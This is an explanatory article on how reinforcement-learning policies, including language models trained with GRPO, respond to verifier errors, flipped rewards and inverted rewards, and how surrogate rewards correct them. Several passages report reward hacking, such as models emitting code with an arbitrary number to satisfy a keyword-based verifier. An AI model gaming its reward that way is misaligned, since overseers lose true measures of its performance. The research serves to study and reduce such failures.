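# What reinforcement learners acquire from noisy, biased or inverted rewards

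## How rewards shape a learner, and how a reward can be wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, the learner, improves by trial and error. The learner takes an action, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself so that actions with high rewards become more frequent. Programs that play Go or Dota 2 learned this way, and developers of large language models such as ChatGPT use it in the later stages of training. The reward often contains errors. A human grader may mark a good answer as bad, a checking program may reject a correct answer because of its format, or a programmer may put a minus sign in the wrong place.

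The *true reward* is the score the designer intends, for example whether an answer to a mathematics problem is correct. The *training reward* is the score the learner receives. Only the training reward is used to update the learner, so its errors can shape the learner's behaviour. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced a widely used training algorithm for language models, notes that all such methods rely fully on the reward signal, although nobody can guarantee that it is reliable. It gives the example of PRM800K, a collection of mathematical solutions in which about 20% of the annotations are wrong, even though well-trained annotators graded the solutions carefully.

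### The learning loop

A learner's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. A game-playing policy assigns a probability to each legal move in a given board position, and a language model's policy assigns one to each possible response to a prompt.

In each turn of the loop, the policy picks an action, and a game, a person or a program returns a reward. The training algorithm compares this reward with a *baseline*, an estimate of the reward the policy usually gets in the same situation. The reward minus the baseline is the *advantage*. If the advantage is positive, the algorithm changes the policy to make the action more likely, and if it is negative, less likely.

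The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this step as the policy-gradient update, here in the form of an early algorithm called REINFORCE:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers inside the policy, and $\Delta\theta$ is the change to them. The step size $\alpha$ is a positive number, $r$ is the reward, $b$ is the baseline, and $r-b$ is the advantage. The policy chooses action $a$ in situation $s$ with probability $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the direction in which to move $\theta$ to make that action more likely. Since $\alpha$ is positive, the sign of the advantage alone determines whether the action's probability rises or falls, and the size of the advantage affects how much it changes.

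Subtracting a baseline from the reward leaves the average update unchanged, as long as the baseline does not depend on the chosen action. Action probabilities always sum to one, so the baseline's effects on the update cancel out over many samples. The baseline is used to reduce the noise in individual updates.

For a language model, a good baseline used to require a second network about as large as the policy itself. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), the algorithm from *DeepSeekMath*, avoids the second network. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, scores each of them, and gives response number $i$ the advantage

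$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of that response, mean is the group's average reward and std is the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around their average. Every token, or word fragment, of the response receives the same advantage. GRPO also clips its updates: it stops pushing a response once the response's probability has already moved by more than a set fraction in the intended direction.

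Suppose a model writes eight answers to a problem, and two receive a reward of 1 while the others receive 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each rewarded answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each unrewarded answer about −0.58. If only one of the eight is rewarded, its advantage rises to about +2.65. Rare successes on hard problems are therefore strongly reinforced, and so are wrong answers that are rewarded by a rare mistake. If all eight answers receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

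### Reward models, verifiers and the KL penalty

Ordinary language has no built-in score as a game does, so in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a separate *reward model* to predict which of two responses people would prefer. The reward model is trained on people's comparisons of pairs of responses, and then scores the policy's responses during training. Its scores are estimates and can be wrong where the comparisons were few or careless.

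For problems with a checkable answer, developers can replace the reward model with a *verifier*, a program or model that checks a response and issues the reward. *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training language models, named this approach *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). In that recipe, a response earns a fixed positive reward if it passes the check and 0 otherwise. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey, groups verifiers by what they do with a response. Answer checkers extract the final answer and compare it with a reference. Execution-based checkers run the response, for instance by putting a program through a set of tests. Model-based verifiers are language models that judge the response.

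Language models enter this stage with abilities that they already have from reading large amounts of text, and careless optimization can destroy those abilities. Many algorithms therefore add a *KL penalty*, a cost for moving away from the starting model's output distribution. The learner then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response that the policy samples, $\mathbb{E}$ the average over such samples, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and grows as they part. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A large $\beta$ holds the policy near its starting point whatever the reward, which also limits how far a wrong reward can lead it. *Reinforcement Learning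 from Human Feedback* notes that many RLVR implementations switch the penalty off entirely, and the policy is then free to follow the verifier's mistakes as far as they lead.

The starting model also matters because an all-or-nothing reward can reinforce only what the policy already produces occasionally. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation word for word. Qwen2-7B, which initially had about a 3.5% chance of producing it, learned the task after about 40 training steps without progress. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and failed entirely. A reward for partial matches could avoid this problem. Similarly, a mistake in the verifier has no effect on a policy whose responses never trigger it.

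Training on an accurate reward may mainly change how often a model gives answers it could already produce. In *DeepSeekMath*, training with GRPO raised a model's score on MATH, a test of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. After training, the model's most common answer to a problem was right more often, but the chance that at least one of several attempts was right did not improve. The paper infers that training made correct answers more frequent without adding much fundamental ability.

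### Shifting, scaling and negating a reward

A training reward can differ from the true reward without doing harm. For example, suppose a policy initially chooses equally often among three actions with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The baseline is the policy's average reward.

| Training reward | Action A | Action B | Action C | Advantages of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5, 0, −0.5 |
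| Add 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 3 | +0.5, 0, −0.5 |
| Double | 2 | 1 | 0 | +1, 0, −1 |
| Multiply by −1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5, 0, +0.5 |

Adding 3 to every reward gives even the worst action a high reward, but it also raises the baseline by 3, so the advantages don't change. Doubling the rewards doubles the advantages and keeps their signs. Multiplying the rewards by minus one reverses the signs, so training favours action C, the worst of the three. Action B starts with an advantage of zero under the negated rewards, but it soon becomes less likely too, because the average reward rises as C becomes more common.

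Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number multiplies every policy's total reward by that number, so the best policy stays the best. Stanford's *CS234 ProblemSession2 Solutions* uses this to rescale the value of any policy to between 0 and 1. With a KL penalty, scaling the reward changes its weight relative to the penalty, so doubling the reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving $\beta$. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards before applying the penalty, so doubling the rewards has no effect there.

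Adding a constant to every reward also preserves the optimal policy, except where episodes can end early. An episode is one complete run of a task, such as a game from the first move to the last. If it lasts $T$ steps, adding a constant $c$ to every step's reward adds $cT$ to the total (ignoring any discount on later rewards). When every episode has the same length, every policy gains the same amount. When the learner's actions affect the length, a positive constant favors longer episodes and a negative one favors shorter episodes. For example, a robot that loses 1 point per step until it leaves a maze does best by taking the fastest way out. If 3 is added to every reward, the robot gains 2 points per step and does best by staying inside.

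*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes how this problem can arise without anyone adding a constant on purpose. When a model learns scores from human preferences, the preferences fix only the differences between scores, so their overall level is arbitrary. If those scores are used as a reward in tasks of varying length, they can accidentally make ending the task look attractive or unattractive. One remedy is to treat each ending as an unlimited series of further steps with a reward of 0. The problem does not arise in the usual setting for language models, because the algorithm treats a whole response as a single action. Experiments with other learners show that adding a constant to the reward can still affect the speed of learning.

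### Random, systematic and inverted errors

A yes-or-no verifier can reward a wrong answer, which is a *false positive*, or fail to reward a correct one, which is a *false negative*. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it rewards, and the false negative rate is the share of correct answers that it does not. These rates vary between verifiers. Gupta and Joshi cite results on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, where a rule-based checker had a false negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives, while a language model used as a verifier had a false negative rate of 16.2% and a false positive rate of 33.6%.

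Both errors affect training through the advantage. In the group of eight answers with two correct ones, a false negative on one correct answer gives it an advantage of about −0.38, the same as the six wrong answers, so training makes it less likely. A false positive on one wrong answer gives that answer an advantage of about +1.29 and reduces the advantage of the two correct answers from 1.73 to 1.29.

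How often a verifier errs matters less for later questions than whether its errors follow a pattern. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, draw the line this way:

- A *random error* does not depend on the prompt or the response once the true reward is fixed. A grader who presses the wrong key on one answer in twenty, whatever the answer looks like, makes random errors.
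- A *systematic error* depends on some property of the prompt or response. A checker that compares text character by character may hold "1/2" and "0.5" to be different answers, and it will do so every time.

The grader's errors in the first case would be systematic if the wrong key presses came mostly on long answers. The rates of random errors stay constant throughout training because nothing the policy does can affect them. Systematic errors can become more or less frequent, because the policy can learn to write decimals where the checker requires them, or to produce whatever a faulty verifier wrongly accepts.

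An *inverted reward* ranks outcomes in the reverse of the intended order. For example, a company might train a system on a customer questionnaire in which 1 means "very satisfied" and 5 means "very dissatisfied", using software that treats higher numbers as better. Inversion can overlap with the other kinds of error. If a verifier flips more than half of its verdicts at random, it rewards wrong answers more often than correct ones. Its reward is then inverted on average, and J, the share of correct answers rewarded minus the share of wrong answers rewarded, is negative. A reward can also rank outcomes in the intended order on most prompts but reverse it on one type of prompt, which is a systematic error with a local inversion.

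Papers on inverted rewards use different operations. *Negating* a reward turns $r$ into $-r$, so 1 becomes −1 and 0 stays 0. *Inverting a label* turns $r$ into $1-r$, so 1 becomes 0 and 0 becomes 1. The two results differ by a constant of 1, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group average, so the advantages are identical in both cases.

Other methods respond differently. Without a baseline, a negated reward pushes correct answers down and leaves wrong ones alone, while an inverted label pushes wrong answers up and leaves correct ones alone, although the two agree on average. A method that discards every answer without a reward of 1 and imitates the rest would copy all the wrong answers under inverted labels and would have nothing to copy under negation. In tasks where episodes can end early, the extra constant can also change the best policy. (If the original rewards are 1 and −1 instead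 of 1 and 0, negation and label inversion are the same thing.)

### What a learner acquires

Rewards affect how well a learner performs its task, as measured by the true reward. They can also teach it habits that the designer did not intend, such as a stock opening phrase, and make it better or worse at tasks that were not part of training.

The training reward alone cannot establish any of these. If a policy answers a share $p$ of its problems correctly, its average training reward under a yes-or-no verifier is

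$$p\,(1-\mathrm{FNR})+(1-p)\,\mathrm{FPR}$$

where FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. An average of 0.9 may come from a policy that is right 90% of the time and a perfect verifier. It may equally come from a policy that is right 80% of the time and a verifier that accepts half of all wrong answers, or from a policy that is never right and has found out how to get 90% of its wrong answers accepted. Under an inverted reward the average goes up as performance goes down. Gupta and Joshi list a case with faulty program tests in which the training reward gained 8.37 points while accuracy on separate problems moved by 0.20.

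The average also fails to show habits, but for a different reason. It measures how much reward the responses earned, but not what earned it. Egashira and colleagues trained models on decimal arithmetic with a verifier that accepted any response containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models opened with it and then mostly calculated correctly. When it was "python", they wrote program code followed by an arbitrary number as its supposed output. Both kinds of response earned the full reward. The researchers could tell them apart because they read the responses and also scored each one with an exact checker that was not used in training.

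The average covers only the prompts in the training set, so it leaves out effects on other tasks. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes the case of Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model whose score on ARC-C, a test of school science questions, fell from 73.9 to 43.9 with a noisy verifier.

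## Random errors in the reward

Because a policy cannot influence random errors, their average effect on training follows from the verifier's two error rates alone.

### How random errors shrink the advantage

Suppose that a verifier has a false positive rate of $a$ and a false negative rate of $b$. A wrong answer then earns $a$ on average, and a correct answer earns $1-b$. If $r^*$ is the true reward (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), a single formula gives the average training reward $r$ in both cases:

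$$\mathbb{E}[\,r\mid r^*\,]=a+(1-a-b)\,r^*$$

Every answer receives the first term, $a$, whether it is correct or not. Subtracting the baseline therefore removes it, just as it removes a constant that someone adds to every reward. What remains is the true reward multiplied by $J$, the difference between the shares of correct and wrong answers rewarded:

$$J=1-a-b$$

For example, let $a=0.1$ and $b=0.3$. Correct answers earn 0.7 on average and wrong answers earn 0.1, so $J=0.6$. If the policy answers half of its problems correctly, the average reward is 0.4. Correct answers then have an average advantage of +0.3 and wrong answers −0.3, compared with +0.5 and −0.5 under a perfect verifier. The errors reduce the average advantages to 60% of their size without changing their signs.

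If the verifier flips every verdict with the same probability $f$, both error rates equal $f$ and $J=1-2f$. Flipping 10% of verdicts gives $J=0.8$, and flipping 40% gives $J=0.2$. At 50%, the reward is a coin toss and $J=0$. Above 50%, $J$ is negative.

All of this holds on average, but in any one batch some correct answers go unrewarded and some wrong answers earn a reward, so the learner needs many samples before the difference between them shows. As $J$ falls, that difference shrinks while the scatter of individual rewards does not. For a policy that is right half the time, the number of samples needed grows as $1/J^2$ under symmetric flips. With 40% of verdicts flipped, the learner needs about 25 times more samples than it would without flips to detect the same difference as reliably. Training averages over many verdicts, but *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) points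 out that choosing the best-scoring answer at test time depends on the few verdicts at the top of the ranking.

GRPO adds a complication because it also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, and random errors change that too. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, derived the effect. If the policy is right with probability $p$, the average training reward is $\mu=a+Jp$ and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$. The gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong answers is then

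$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}}$$

With a perfect verifier the gap is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is never smaller. The table works out both for the verifier with $a=0.1$ and $b=0.3$.

| Share of correct answers | Gap, perfect verifier | Gap, noisy verifier | Share of the gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.33 | 1.64 | 49% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.22 | 61% |
| 90% | 3.33 | 1.25 | 38% |

With a perfect verifier, GRPO strongly amplifies rare successes and rare failures. Random errors keep the rewards spread out, so the policy loses most of that amplification as well as the factor $J$.

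### A model of learning under random errors

A smaller advantage could mean the policy reaches the same accuracy later or never reaches it. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, built a mathematical model of GRPO to find out which.

The model treats each response as a single action and sorts the possible responses to a prompt into *modes*, which are recurring ways of answering, such as a standard solution path or a typical mistake. Thousands of differently worded responses can belong to the same mode. Each mode leads to either a correct or a wrong answer. The policy gives every mode a probability, and $w$ is the total probability of the wrong modes, so accuracy is $1-w$.

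Training moves probability from modes with below-average advantage to modes with above-average advantage. Biologists use equations of the same form, called replicator equations, to describe natural selection, in which a type spreads if it is fitter than the population average.

The simplest version has one correct mode and one wrong mode. The policy holds an internal score for the wrong mode, and a higher score means a higher $w$. Each update changes the score by an amount proportional to $w(1-w)$, because the learner can compare the modes only if it samples both, and to the gap in advantage, $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the training reward. A change in the score in turn changes $w$ by a factor of $w(1-w)$, since probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly respond. Putting the steps together gives

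$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $t$ counts training steps. Everything on the right apart from $J$ is positive as long as the policy sometimes gives each kind of answer, so the sign of $J$ alone sets the direction:

- If $J$ is above zero, $w$ keeps falling and accuracy approaches 100%.
- If $J$ is zero, the average change is zero. The policy still moves, because each update rests on a small group of samples, but it moves at random. Rad and colleagues compare this to genetic drift.
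- If $J$ is below zero, $w$ keeps rising and accuracy approaches zero.

With more than two modes, the direction of $w$ still depends only on $J$. When $J$ is positive, the correct mode that starts out most likely eventually displaces the other correct modes, while the remaining probability of wrong answers spreads evenly over the wrong modes. The policy therefore ends up with one way of solving each problem, even if it started with several. This also happens with a perfect verifier, and random errors only delay it.

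Rad and colleagues conclude that as long as $J$ is positive, errors change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. They estimate that training takes roughly twice as many steps with a verifier at $J=0.5$ as with a perfect one.

That estimate is too favourable for the last stretch of training, because $\sigma$ changes along with $J$. With $a=0.1$ and $b=0.3$, the two-mode equation implies that raising accuracy from 10% to 90% takes about 1.9 times as long as with a perfect verifier, and raising it from 90% to 99% takes about five times as long. The remaining error eventually falls in proportion to $1/t^2$ if the verifier has no false negatives, but only in proportion to $1/t$ if it has some, because false negatives keep the rewards spread out even when nearly every answer is correct.

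### Testing the model on programming problems

Rad and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs for 10,239 problems. Tests checked whether each program worked, and the researchers flipped the verdicts independently at chosen rates. They used GRPO, comparing eight programs per problem, without a KL penalty, and each run lasted 1,410 steps. The table gives the share of 594 separate problems that the model solved on its first attempt, averaged over five runs. Before training, the model solved 12.8%.

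| False positive rate | False negative rate | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The direction of learning matches the sign of $J$ in every row. The speed matches the size of $J$ less well in the last row, where the model lost nearly all of its ability even though $J$ was only slightly below zero. Rad and colleagues suspect that the responses became longer and ran into the length limit. The training software gives no reward to a cut-off response, which adds false negatives and lowers $J$ further.

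At $J=0.3$, the model did better with a verifier that rejected 70% of correct programs than with one that accepted 70% of wrong ones. Rad and colleagues link this to the $1/t^2$ and $1/t$ rules, but those rules predict that the verifier without false negatives should do better in the end. The standard deviation explains the result better. Early in training most programs are wrong, so a verifier with many false positives rewards most programs, and a correct one barely stands out. A verifier with only false negatives gives few rewards, but always to correct programs. For a problem the model solves 12.8% of the time, the formula for the gap in advantage gives 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives.

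Those values assume very large groups. In a group of eight, the advantage of the false-negative verifier is smaller, because on such a problem it rewards no answers in about 73% of groups, and the model learns nothing from them. False negatives become the more harmful error once the model solves a problem more than half the time, because they then obscure the rare wrong answers. So false positives do more harm on problems that the model usually fails, which was the typical case in this experiment, but the formula does not support a general rule. The measured difference was only 1.4 points.

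### Flipping whole questions and single answers

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, tested much higher error rates on mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO, an older algorithm that takes its baseline from a second network, and used no KL penalty. They picked questions at random and flipped the reward for all four of the model's answers to each one. The model's score on MATH-500 started at about 5%. It peaked at 75.85% without flips and at 72.02% with 40% of questions flipped. With 50% flipped, training collapsed.

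The failure at 50% agrees with the analysis above, because $J$ is then zero. The result at 40% is surprisingly good, given that $J$ is only 0.2. The model had little chance to memorize the false rewards, because the reported 150 steps, at 128 questions each, cover at most 19,200 of the 57,000 training questions.

Part of the explanation is that most of the improvement did not require knowing which answers were correct. In a second experiment, Lv and colleagues ignored correctness and rewarded the model for using any of 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "First I need to". The score on MATH-500 peaked at 70.21%, then declined as the model kept reconsidering its answers until it ran out of space. Checking the answers accurately therefore added only 5.64 points to the peak, and flipping the rewards for 40% of the questions lowered the score by 3.83 points. That loss is about two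 thirds of what accurate checking contributed, though it is small compared with the whole climb from 5%. A later section covers random and wrong rewards that raised test scores.

Lv and colleagues chose to flip the rewards for all answers to a question together because they expected flips of single answers to do little harm. They argued that if only some correct answers to a question earn a reward, the reward merely becomes sparser and learning slower. This argument does not address the wrong answers that single flips reward.

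*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) reports the opposite pattern on programming tasks. According to Gupta and Joshi, flipping up to 15% of whole groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of a run without flips. Flipping just 10% of single samples lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

GRPO's advantage calculation can explain this. If all eight answers in a group are correct and their rewards flip together, the rewards are still equal and the model doesn't change. If only one reward flips, that answer gets an advantage of about −2.65 and the other seven get about +0.38, although all eight are equally good. On a problem that the model always fails, a single flip instead gives one wrong answer an advantage of about +2.65. Flips of single samples thus cause strong updates on problems where there was nothing to learn. They also affect more groups: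 when each sample flips with a probability of 10%, about 57% of groups of eight contain at least one flip, compared with 10% when whole groups flip.

The two kinds of error also affect groups with both correct and wrong answers differently. Flipping all the rewards in a group reverses every advantage but leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so a flip probability of $f$ multiplies the average signal by exactly $1-2f$. Flipping the rewards of single answers usually also increases the standard deviation, which shrinks the signal further. For a policy that is right 90% of the time, a 10% flip rate leaves 80% of the signal if whole groups are flipped, but only about 62% if single answers are flipped and the groups are large.

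Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately, from 5% to 50% each. The best average test reward was 0.878 with 50% false positives and 5% false negatives, and 0.896 with the rates exchanged. They warn against concluding from this that one kind of error is more harmful. When errors affect whole groups, accepting all the wrong answers in a group or rejecting all the correct ones gives every answer the same reward, so the model learns nothing about correctness from that group. Exchanging the two rates should therefore make no difference. Each combination was also run with only one random seed.

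Errors in real verifiers fall between flips of single samples and flips of whole groups. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) measured these errors on answers from Qwen2.5 models and found that mistakes within a group tend to occur together, mainly on questions whose answers have a complex form. Gupta and Joshi give the correlation as 0.53 across eight answers, though part of it may arise because some questions are harder than others. Correlated mistakes weaken the assumption, which developers often make, that the group average cancels out individual mistakes. Xin's preliminary comparison suggests that the correlation is higher for stronger policies, whose answers to a question resemble each other more.

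### When random errors lower the final accuracy

Random errors change how fast a policy learns, but not what it eventually learns, if it trains for as long as it needs, without a KL penalty, and in steps small enough for the errors to average out. Real training often violates all three conditions.

Developers usually fix the number of training steps in advance, so a policy that learns more slowly is less accurate when training stops. In the programming experiment, even the model trained with the $J=0.7$ verifier was 2.2 points behind the model trained with the perfect verifier after 1,410 steps. All the runs with a positive $J$ were consistent with eventually reaching the same accuracy, but Rad and colleagues note that the runs were too short to show this.

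A KL penalty changes the outcome even with unlimited time, because training settles where the pull of the reward and the pull of the penalty balance. Random errors weaken only the pull of the reward, so the balance lies closer to the starting model. In the idealized analysis by El Mansouri and colleagues, the final accuracy $p$ satisfies

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\log\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}{1-p_{\mathrm{ref}}}+\frac{J}{\beta\sigma}$$

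where $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the accuracy of the starting model, $\beta$ the strength of the penalty and $\sigma$ again the standard deviation of the training reward. The left side is the accuracy written as log-odds, so the formula gives how far training can raise the odds of a correct answer. Suppose that the starting model is right 20% of the time and the penalty is strong, with $\beta=1$. A perfect verifier then leads to an accuracy of about 68%, while the verifier with $a=0.1$ and $b=0.3$ leads to about 46%. More training would not close the gap.

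El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, with a fixed penalty, random errors always lower this final accuracy but leave it above the starting model's as long as $J$ is positive. Rad and colleagues reach a compatible result. In their model, reducing $\beta$ towards zero brings the policy back towards full accuracy, so a developer with a noisy verifier could weaken the penalty, but this would also reduce its protection against errors that the policy can exploit.

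El Mansouri and colleagues trained several models with independent random flips in the reward, and Gupta and Joshi put the resulting losses at between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending strongly on the model. The training used a fixed number of passes through the data and a KL penalty, so both of the effects just described applied. It also left out GRPO's usual clipping. In a short test, restoring the clipping raised the result under noise by about 6 points. In the model by Rad and colleagues, clipping doesn't change the average direction of learning, but that result holds only for small steps. The test suggests that real steps can be large enough for a few mistaken rewards to harm learning before later samples correct them. Some of the largest losses may therefore be due more to the missing clipping than to the noise itself. The next section describes how El Mansouri and colleagues then corrected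 the rewards using the known error rates.

The starting model also matters. Lv and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B tolerated flips about as well as the 7B model, whereas Llama-3.1-8B learned less even from accurate rewards and handled noise poorly. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were flipped on 30% of questions. The formula predicts slower learning but no collapse in that case, because $J$ was still 0.4, twice its value in the run that took Qwen2.5-7B to 72.02%.

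Lv and colleagues attribute the contrast to what the models learned before reinforcement learning. They argue that a Qwen model's wrong answers often contain sound reasoning, more than a weaker model's do, so rewarding them by mistake still reinforces something useful. The success of the phrase reward with Qwen supports this explanation, though it does not show why Llama collapsed instead of just failing to improve. Another possible reason is that a model that rarely answers correctly has few correct answers to average over, so chance can outweigh a small positive $J$.

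Related experiments suggest that the effect of poor rewards depends on the fit between model and task. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) compared Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on several kinds of problem and found that both tolerated poor rewards on tasks they were already good at. Llama did not tolerate them on mathematics, and neither model did on difficult logic puzzles. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced the reference answers to some questions with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all the references were wrong, while Llama models earned high training rewards but did worse on new problems. Unlike random errors, these favour a particular wrong answer that the model can learn, but the two model families differed in the same way.

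Tolerance was also lower on open-ended questions, where Lv and colleagues used reward models of different accuracy. The policy trained with a reward model that agreed with human preferences 85% of the time had a net win rate (the share of comparisons won minus the share lost) of only 4% against the policy trained with a 75% agreement model, but 25% against the one trained with a 65% agreement model. The least accurate reward model's scores were also closer together, and the experiment could not separate the effect of this from that of its higher error rate. A reward model's mistakes are also unlikely to be random in the sense used here, because it judges similar responses in similar ways.

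## Correcting a reward whose error rate is known

A developer who knows how often a verifier errs in each direction can undo the effect of random errors on the average reward. Researchers first used the idea to train classifiers on mislabelled data, and *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2020) extended it to reinforcement learning.

### The surrogate reward

The method starts from a *confusion matrix*, a table with one row for each true reward and one column for each observed reward. Each entry is the probability of observing that column's reward when the true reward is that row's. For the verifier with a false positive rate of $a=0.1$ and a false negative rate of $b=0.3$, the matrix is

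$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1-a & a\\ b & 1-b\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.9 & 0.1\\ 0.3 & 0.7\end{pmatrix}$$

The first row describes wrong answers and the second describes correct ones. The learner replaces each observed reward with a *surrogate reward*, a number chosen so that its average equals the true reward. If $\hat r_0$ replaces an observed 0 and $\hat r_1$ replaces an observed 1, the two numbers must satisfy

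$$0.9\,\hat r_0+0.1\,\hat r_1=0,\qquad 0.3\,\hat r_0+0.7\,\hat r_1=1$$

Solving these equations amounts to multiplying the list of true reward values by the inverse of $C$. For a yes-or-no verifier the solution is

$$\hat r=\frac{r-a}{J}$$

where $r$ is the observed reward and $J$, which is 0.6 here, is also the determinant of the matrix. An observed 1 therefore becomes 1.5 and an observed 0 becomes about −0.17. A correct answer then earns $0.7\times1.5-0.3\times0.17=1$ on average, and a wrong answer earns $0.1\times1.5-0.9\times0.17=0$.

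Dividing by $J$ also multiplies the variance of the observed reward by $1/J^2$. If the policy is right half the time, the variance rises from 0.24 to 0.67, while the variance of the true reward is 0.25. The average difference in reward between correct and wrong answers and the standard deviation both grow by a factor of $1/J$, so the learner needs as many samples as before to tell the answers apart. Wang and colleagues proved that Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the future reward of every action in every situation, still converges to the best policy with surrogate rewards. Their upper limit on the number of samples it needs grows as $1/J^2$ for binary rewards.

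Random errors in a yes-or-no verifier with a positive $J$ only shift and scale the average reward, so the correction matters mainly when episode lengths vary or training includes a KL penalty. With three or more reward levels, errors can change which action looks best. Suppose one action truly earns 5 and another earns 10, but a faulty sensor reports the 10 as 0 60% of the time. The better action then appears to earn only 4 on average, so the learner prefers the worse one. If the sensor makes no other errors, the surrogate reward replaces every observed 10 with 25, which brings the average back to 10.

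The formula also works when $J$ is negative. If the verifier accepts 90% of wrong answers and only 30% of correct ones, $J$ is −0.6, and the surrogate reward is −0.17 for an accepted answer and 1.5 for a rejected one. A verifier that is usually wrong is therefore as useful as one that is usually right, if the developer knows its error rates.

Wang and colleagues report that surrogate rewards raised PPO's average score on five Atari games by 84.6% at an error rate of 10% and by 80.8% at 30%. In some tasks, the learner did better than with the true reward. They suspect that the extra variance made the learner explore more.

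### Estimating the error rates

Developers rarely know the confusion matrix in advance. Wang and colleagues estimate it from repeated observations. If a robot enters the same room 100 times and its sensor reports a reward of 1 on 90 visits and 0 on 10, the true reward is probably 1, and the ten zeros count as false negatives. This works only if the true reward for an action never varies, because a perfect sensor would produce the same record if the true reward were 1 on 90 visits and 0 on the other 10.

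A language model seldom writes the same long response twice, so developers need another way to estimate a reward model's error rates. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of their training problems, for which they knew the correct answers. They corrupted half of those answers by changing numbers or adding bugs to programs, then counted how often a reward model misjudged each half. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, this gave 747 correct and 747 wrong answers. One reward model had a false positive rate of 2.0% and a false negative rate of 39.2%, and another had rates of 21.6% and 32.4%. With 95% confidence, their estimates of $J$ were within about 18% and 24% of the true values. These bounds apply only to the artificial mistakes, and a reward model may miss a policy's own mistakes more often.

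Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, estimate the false negative rate during training. They send a random 10% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejects to TinyV, a small language model that serves as a second verifier. If the checker accepts 400 answers and rejects 600, and TinyV overturns 10 of the 60 rejections it reviews, then about 100 of the 600 rejections are false negatives. Adding these to the 400 accepted answers gives 500 correct answers, so the estimated false negative rate is 100 out of 500, or 20%. The calculation treats every accepted answer as correct, and it counts each wrong answer that TinyV accepts as a false negative. A moving average lets the estimate follow changes in the policy.

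### Learning the reward without known error rates

Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025), in *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, do not need to know the error rates because they train a second network, the *distributional reward critic*, alongside the policy. They divide the range of rewards into intervals. Given a situation, an action and the situation that follows, the critic predicts how often the observed reward will fall into each interval. If an observed reward lies outside the most likely interval, the method shifts it there.

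For example, suppose rewards range from 0 to 10 and are divided into five intervals of width 2. If the learner observes 9.3 but the critic assigns the highest probability to the interval from 2 to 4, the method moves the reward down by three intervals, to 3.3. The critic can pool evidence from similar situations, so it does not need many observations of exactly the same one. This also removes much of the scatter that a surrogate reward would amplify.

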